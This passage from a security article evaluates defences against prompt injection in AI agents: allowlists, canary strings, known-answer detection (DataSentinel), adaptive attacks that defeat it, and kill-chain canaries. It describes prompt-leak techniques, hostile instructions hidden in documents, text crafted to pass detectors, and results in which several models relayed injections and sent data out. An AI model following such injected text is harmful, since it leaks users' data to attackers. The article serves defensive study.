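An outbound allowlist is a simpler defence. It lists the servers that programs in the sandbox may contact, and the software refuses every other connection. In the original contracts example, the request to the unknown server would have failed, whether an injection or a mistake had caused it. It would also have failed if the agent had paraphrased the contract or taken an unmarked file, and a canary search would have missed both cases. NVIDIA lists missing outbound controls among four failures it typically saw in agents that testers could exploit.

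Such a list can also reduce the number of approvals. When Claude Code began running in a sandbox that denied network access by default and let the agent write only in its own workspace, Anthropic saw permission prompts fall by 84%. But an agent that researches new suppliers on the open web can't do its job with a short list of servers, and *APPA* notes that coarse allowlists make agents less useful. A list of outside servers also doesn't stop an injection that changes the bank details inside the sandbox.

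Leaks can still go through permitted destinations, as when Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the allowlist as permission to use everything the domain offers, including file uploads to other people's accounts. It fixed this leak with a proxy inside the agent's virtual machine that accepts only requests with that machine's session token, so the attacker's key no longer works there. The check has to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

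Code in a sandbox may also be able to reach servers that aren't on the list. Anthropic's developer documentation warns that this is possible with its sandbox proxy, which by default relies on the hostname that a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

If a company uses an allowlist, canaries are most useful for checking messages to destinations that it can't block. The haulage firm's mail server has to be on the list because the company sends the firm's contract there. If the agent attached a competitor's contract by mistake, the allowlist would let the message through. A canary search of the outgoing mail could still catch it, because the register would show that the competitor's reference doesn't belong in a message to that firm.

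## Can a canary be made to detect the injection itself?

The reference in the haulage contract shows that text has moved, whatever the cause. Some developers have tried to use random strings to detect the hostile instructions too. They have hidden a string in the agent's own instructions to see whether an attacker can extract it, or told a model to repeat a string while it reads a suspect document. Testers have also put a string in the attack itself.

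### A secret word in the system prompt

The system prompt is the text a developer places before the user's message to tell the model its purpose and how to behave. Some attackers try to make the model repeat this text, because it helps them copy the product and may describe the tools the agent can use. Security researchers call this attack a prompt leak and count it as a kind of prompt injection.

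Rebuff and Vigil, two open-source tools for detecting injections, both use a canary to check for prompt leaks. Each generates a random word, encloses it in special characters, puts it at the top of the system prompt and then searches the model's answers for it. Rebuff's word has eight characters and Vigil's has sixteen, so a chance match is very unlikely. If the word appears in an answer, the model has repeated something from its system prompt, probably because somebody asked for it.

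Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested both checks on a small GPT-3.5 agent that could list and read documents. They collected 11,000 requests, in eleven classes of 1,000, that reliably made the agent reveal its system prompt. Some requests simply asked for the prompt. Others told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, contained a long run of repeated characters, made the model begin its answer by agreeing, used altered spelling, or combined these techniques.

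Vigil's check detected none of the 11,000. Gakh and Bahsi describe Rebuff's result as zero too, although their table gives a detection rate of 1% in four of the eleven classes. Rebuff can also save any request that triggers the canary, so that it recognises similar ones later, but this happens so rarely that it would have almost no requests to save.

The attacks had worked, and the answers contained the system prompt without the canary. The attacker had asked for the model's "instructions", and Gakh and Bahsi suggest that the model did not treat a random word as part of them. Vigil's special characters also resemble comment markers in code, so the model may have skipped the word as a comment. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from trying prompts by hand, not from a controlled test.

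Moving the word between two sentences of the system prompt didn't help Vigil, and it helped Rebuff on only a few requests. Gakh and Bahsi then added a line to Rebuff's version, telling the model that it had a secret and should include the secret only if somebody asked for its instructions. Detection rose to between 41% and 94%, depending on the class, with an average of 72%. The plain requests were the hardest to detect.

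With the added line, the canary detects an attempt to extract the model's instructions only if the model recognises the attempt and includes the word in its reply, so the check depends on the judgement of the model under attack. It can also flag harmless requests. Gakh and Bahsi give no separate false positive rate for the new version, but Rebuff's four checks together wrongly flagged 34 of 1,000 harmless requests. The other three checks can account for at most 28 of these, so the canary seems to have caused at least six. At that rate, the 4,400 monthly runs on the contracts folder would produce about 26 false alarms.

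Other detectors did better in the same test. A classifier trained on known injections, run through Vigil, flagged 98.6% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless requests. Software could also search the answers for pieces of the system prompt. That would probably have caught most of these leaks, since the answers contained its text, but it takes more computing and fails if the attacker gets the model to encode or rearrange the text.

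The canary figures apply only to GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The same 11,000 requests succeeded about 2% of the time against GPT-4o and 19% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a check on a newer model would have to catch a different mix of attacks.

Even a perfect version of this check would miss the supplier who hides instructions in his contract, because he wants the haulage firm's prices, not the system prompt. If the agent emails him the contract, the secret word stays in the system prompt. Gakh and Bahsi tested only requests typed by a user, and they leave tests of instructions hidden in documents to future work.

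### Telling a model to repeat a secret

Known-answer detection reverses the test by raising the alarm when the string is missing. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. Before the agent reads a document, the defender gives it to a separate model, preceded by a prompt to repeat a random secret, such as DGDSGNH, and ignore the text that follows. The model should return the secret if the document contains only information, but if the document contains instructions, the model may follow those instead and return something else.

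Let g be the detecting model, s the instruction that contains the secret k, and x the document. The rule is

flag x if k does not appear in g(s + x)

where s + x is the instruction followed by the document. The check registers that something in the document distracted the detecting model. Unlike an alarm on the haulage reference, a flag points to the document that contains the hostile instructions. The company could check all forty contracts this way and hold back the supplier's before the agent opened it.

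The check works only if the detecting model is easy to distract. Liu and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained to resist injections, and it missed 99% of the attacks because it kept returning the secret. When the same model did the real task, 5% of the missed attacks succeeded. A model can resist an injection during the check and follow it afterwards because different instructions come before the document in each case.

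With an ordinary model, known-answer detection wrongly flagged 1% to 10% of clean texts, depending on the kind of text. At 10%, it would needlessly hold back four of the forty contracts. It also missed up to 21% of the injections produced by an automatically optimised attack.

DataSentinel trains the detecting model to be more gullible. The training is a game between a simulated attacker and the detector:

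1. The attacker searches for a string of characters to place before an injection. With this string, the detector should still return the secret, while the agent's own model carries out the injected task.
2. The training adjusts the detector so that it no longer returns the secret for those texts but still returns it for clean ones.
3. The attacker starts again with the new detector.

Let L(x) measure how far the detector's output for a text x is from the secret, and T(x) how far the agent's output is from what the attacker wants. The attacker chooses x to maximise

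−L(x) − α × T(x)

and the training adjusts the detector to minimise

β × (average L for clean texts) − (average L for contaminated texts)

The weights α and β balance the two goals on each side, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1. Three rounds were enough, and the training took about three hours on one graphics processor, which they estimate would cost 90 cents to rent. Checking a text took 1.6 seconds, while the model doing the task itself took about 15 seconds.

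Liu and colleagues tested the trained detector on 35,700 contaminated texts, using nine existing attacks. It missed at most 7% of the texts in any combination of attack and task, and usually none. It wrongly flagged one of 700 clean texts. Against attacks designed to evade it, the detector missed no more than 6% in six of the seven tasks.

In the remaining task, the detector missed 87% of attacks. The application was supposed to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The attacker could change that judgement by slanting the text, without giving any instructions, so the detector had nothing to find. Similarly, a supplier could word a contract to make its prices look lower in the summary.

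The false alarm rate for contracts is probably higher than one in 700. The clean texts included SMS messages and sentences from film reviews, which seldom contain instructions. Contracts are full of instructions, such as where to send a notice, and Liu and colleagues warn that legitimate instructions in a document can set off the detector.

### How hostile text passes the check

DataSentinel's designers assume that the attacker doesn't know the secret, as with a key in cryptography. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, argue that the attacker doesn't need to know it. The secret and the hostile text are in the same context window, so the text can get the detecting model to return the secret even though the attacker has never seen it. The agent's model reads the same document after different instructions, and an attacker can write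 text whose effect depends on the instructions before it, so that the document passes the check and still misdirects the agent.

The detector can miss such a text in two ways. It may ignore the hostile text and follow the defender's instruction, with probability ε₁. Or it may follow the hostile text, which leads it to return the secret anyway, with probability ε₂. The chance of a miss is

P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂

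Making the detector more gullible lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂.

Choudhary and colleagues compared the trained detector with the untrained version of the same model, Mistral-7B. The ranges in the table cover seven kinds of task that an attacker might inject.

| Result | Untrained model | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts wrongly flagged | 79–100% | 0–1% |
| Earlier attack missed | 0.8–8.5% | 0% |
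| Attack that adapts to the check missed | 4.5–11.7% | 46.5–98.7% |

The training produced a detector that can tell clean texts from earlier attacks, but one that is very easy to fool for an attacker who knows how the check works. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from these figures that the training does not really improve robustness. That is too harsh, because the untrained model flagged nearly everything, including most of the clean texts, and so could hardly miss an attack. Liu and colleagues measured far fewer false alarms with an ordinary model, so the two papers' starting points seem to have differed.

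DataSentinel caught 53.5% of the adapted attacks when the injected task was summarisation, the task in its training data, and between 1.3% and 12.7% for each of the other six tasks. In another test with 500 different random secrets, the hostile text made the detector return the secret 94.8% of the time. An attack must also work on the agent's model after passing the check, and one kind of hostile text did both about 89% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet.

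Liu and colleagues had tested a similar attack, also handwritten and dependent on the preceding instructions. DataSentinel missed none of those texts, but with the same injected task, it missed 93.7% of the texts in Choudhary and colleagues' version. Perfect detection of one wording is therefore weak evidence that DataSentinel will detect another, and an attacker can try many wordings.

The attack would be somewhat harder to use on the contracts folder. Choudhary and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the form of the defender's instruction, and their texts contained only the attack, while the supplier would need to put his in a believable contract. They argue that hiding the form of the instruction wouldn't solve the problem, because the check, unlike the agent's real task, always has a fixed answer. They don't measure how well an attacker would do without knowing the form.

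Choudhary and colleagues recommend examining how the detecting model reaches its output, not just the output itself. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on DataSentinel, do this in *PIShield*. They train a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise prompts that contain injected instructions, similar to the activation probe in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, so the check doesn't rely on a secret that the hostile text could make the model return.

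### A canary inside a test injection

Testers who write the injection themselves can put a canary in it and follow it through the system. Red teams already use canaries to check whether an agent has sent data out. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) use canaries to find where an attack stops. Each of their injections told the agent to send a report to an attacker's address and contained the word SECRET followed by eight random characters. Their software recorded the furthest stage at which this string appeared.

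| Stage | Where the string appears |
|---|---|
| Exposed | In the result of a tool that an agent used |
| Persisted | In something that an agent saved to shared memory |
| Relayed | In what a second agent read from that memory |
| Executed | In the arguments of an outgoing tool call |

Wang and Zhang did 950 runs with five models, including harmless runs for comparison. In one scenario, the first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, and the second agent read the summary and sent a report. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat v3, the canary got through all four stages every time. With GPT-5-mini, it reached the saved summary in 3 of 20 runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never reached the summary in 40 runs, although the first agent always read the poisoned page. These results are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% for the Claude models.

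A single success rate would not have shown that the Claude models stopped the attack at the summary. It could also have made GPT-5-mini look safer than it was. No attack on that model succeeded in 18 runs with PDF files, but according to the stage records, it never opened a PDF. Wang and Zhang attribute this to a problem with how it called tools and exclude those runs from further analysis.

Whether DeepSeek followed an injection depended heavily on how it entered the system. The model followed none of 24 injections that were already in the agent's memory when the run began, but all eight that arrived in a tool's results. Testing only one of these routes would have made the model look either completely safe or completely unsafe.

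The order of the models may matter too. When GPT-4o-mini read the document and saved the notes, and Claude Haiku read the notes and sent the report, the canary went out in two of three runs. With only three runs, the true rate could be from 21% to 94%. Claude Haiku may remove an injection from a web page it is summarising but follow one it finds in another agent's notes.

Wang and Zhang also tested a filter on what agents save to memory, a second model that screens outgoing queries, labels that mark tool results as documents, and all three together. In two of the scenarios, none of these stopped any attack on GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek in eight runs per combination. They explain that each defence covers a route the injection didn't take. That fits the query screener, because the injection came in with the results. It fits the memory filter less well, because in one of those scenarios the first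 agent did save the poisoned text to memory. No attack succeeded with the same filter in 12 runs with PDFs, so its failure in the earlier test remains unexplained.

The stage records track the canary string, which can become separated from the instructions around it. A summary might leave out the string but keep the instruction in other words, and the record would then wrongly show that the attack had stopped. Wang and Zhang also count any outgoing call that contains the canary as a successful attack, even if the agent is only quoting it in a warning. In three PDF runs, GPT-4o-mini passed the canary to the second agent, which never sent it out. Wang and Zhang suggest that the first agent may have paraphrased the instruction too weakly for the second to follow.

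This method can't reveal an unknown attacker's injection, because the attacker won't put the company's canary in the hidden instructions. To recognise attacks without a canary, Wang and Zhang measured how far each step an agent took departed from its task. With GPT-4o-mini and a poisoned memory, attacked runs looked like harmless ones until the step that sent the data out. A classifier that used this and other features of the runs scored an AUROC of 0.853 on kinds of attack it had already seen, but between 0.39 and 0.57 on a new kind, about as good as guessing.

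A defender would also have little time to act. GPT-4o-mini usually sent the data one step after reading the injection, though DeepSeek sometimes waited up to 12 steps and finished its legitimate task first. Wang and Zhang had more success tracing attacks afterwards. They compared the words in an outgoing call with everything the agent had read, and found the correct source in all 22 compromised runs they examined. The security officer could use the same comparison after an alarm on the haulage reference, since it doesn't require a canary in the injection.

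The company could put a test injection in a copy of the contracts folder and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or added a tool. If the canary reached an outgoing email, the officer would know that the agent follows that kind of instruction and which steps failed to stop it.

### What each result can tell the defender

| Design | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves possible |
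|---|---|---|
| Secret word in the system prompt | The model repeated the word, probably because somebody asked for its instructions | A leak of the prompt without the word, or any injection with another aim |
| Known-answer detection | Something in the document distracted the detecting model, perhaps a legitimate instruction | Hostile text that adapts to the check, or slanted text without instructions |
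| Canary in a test injection | That injection reached the stage where the string appeared | Success by any injection that the testers did not write |

Of these designs, only known-answer detection can flag a stranger's injection before the agent reads it. How much the officer can conclude from a flag or a pass depends on whether attackers have adapted to the check. Suppose that agents receive a million documents, 100 of which contain an injection, and that the detector catches all 100 but also wrongly flags one clean document in 700. It then flags about 1,430 clean documents, so about 6.5% of the flagged documents contain an injection, and a document that passes contains none.

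If the attackers know the method and the detector catches only 5% of their texts, as it did for one task in Choudhary and colleagues' test, about 0.35% of the flagged documents are hostile. The other 95 of every 100 injections reach the agent. A document that passes the detector still has about a 95 in a million chance of containing an injection, compared with 100 in a million before the check. Some of those 95 injections might still set off an alarm later if they made the agent send out a marked document, such as the haulage contract.
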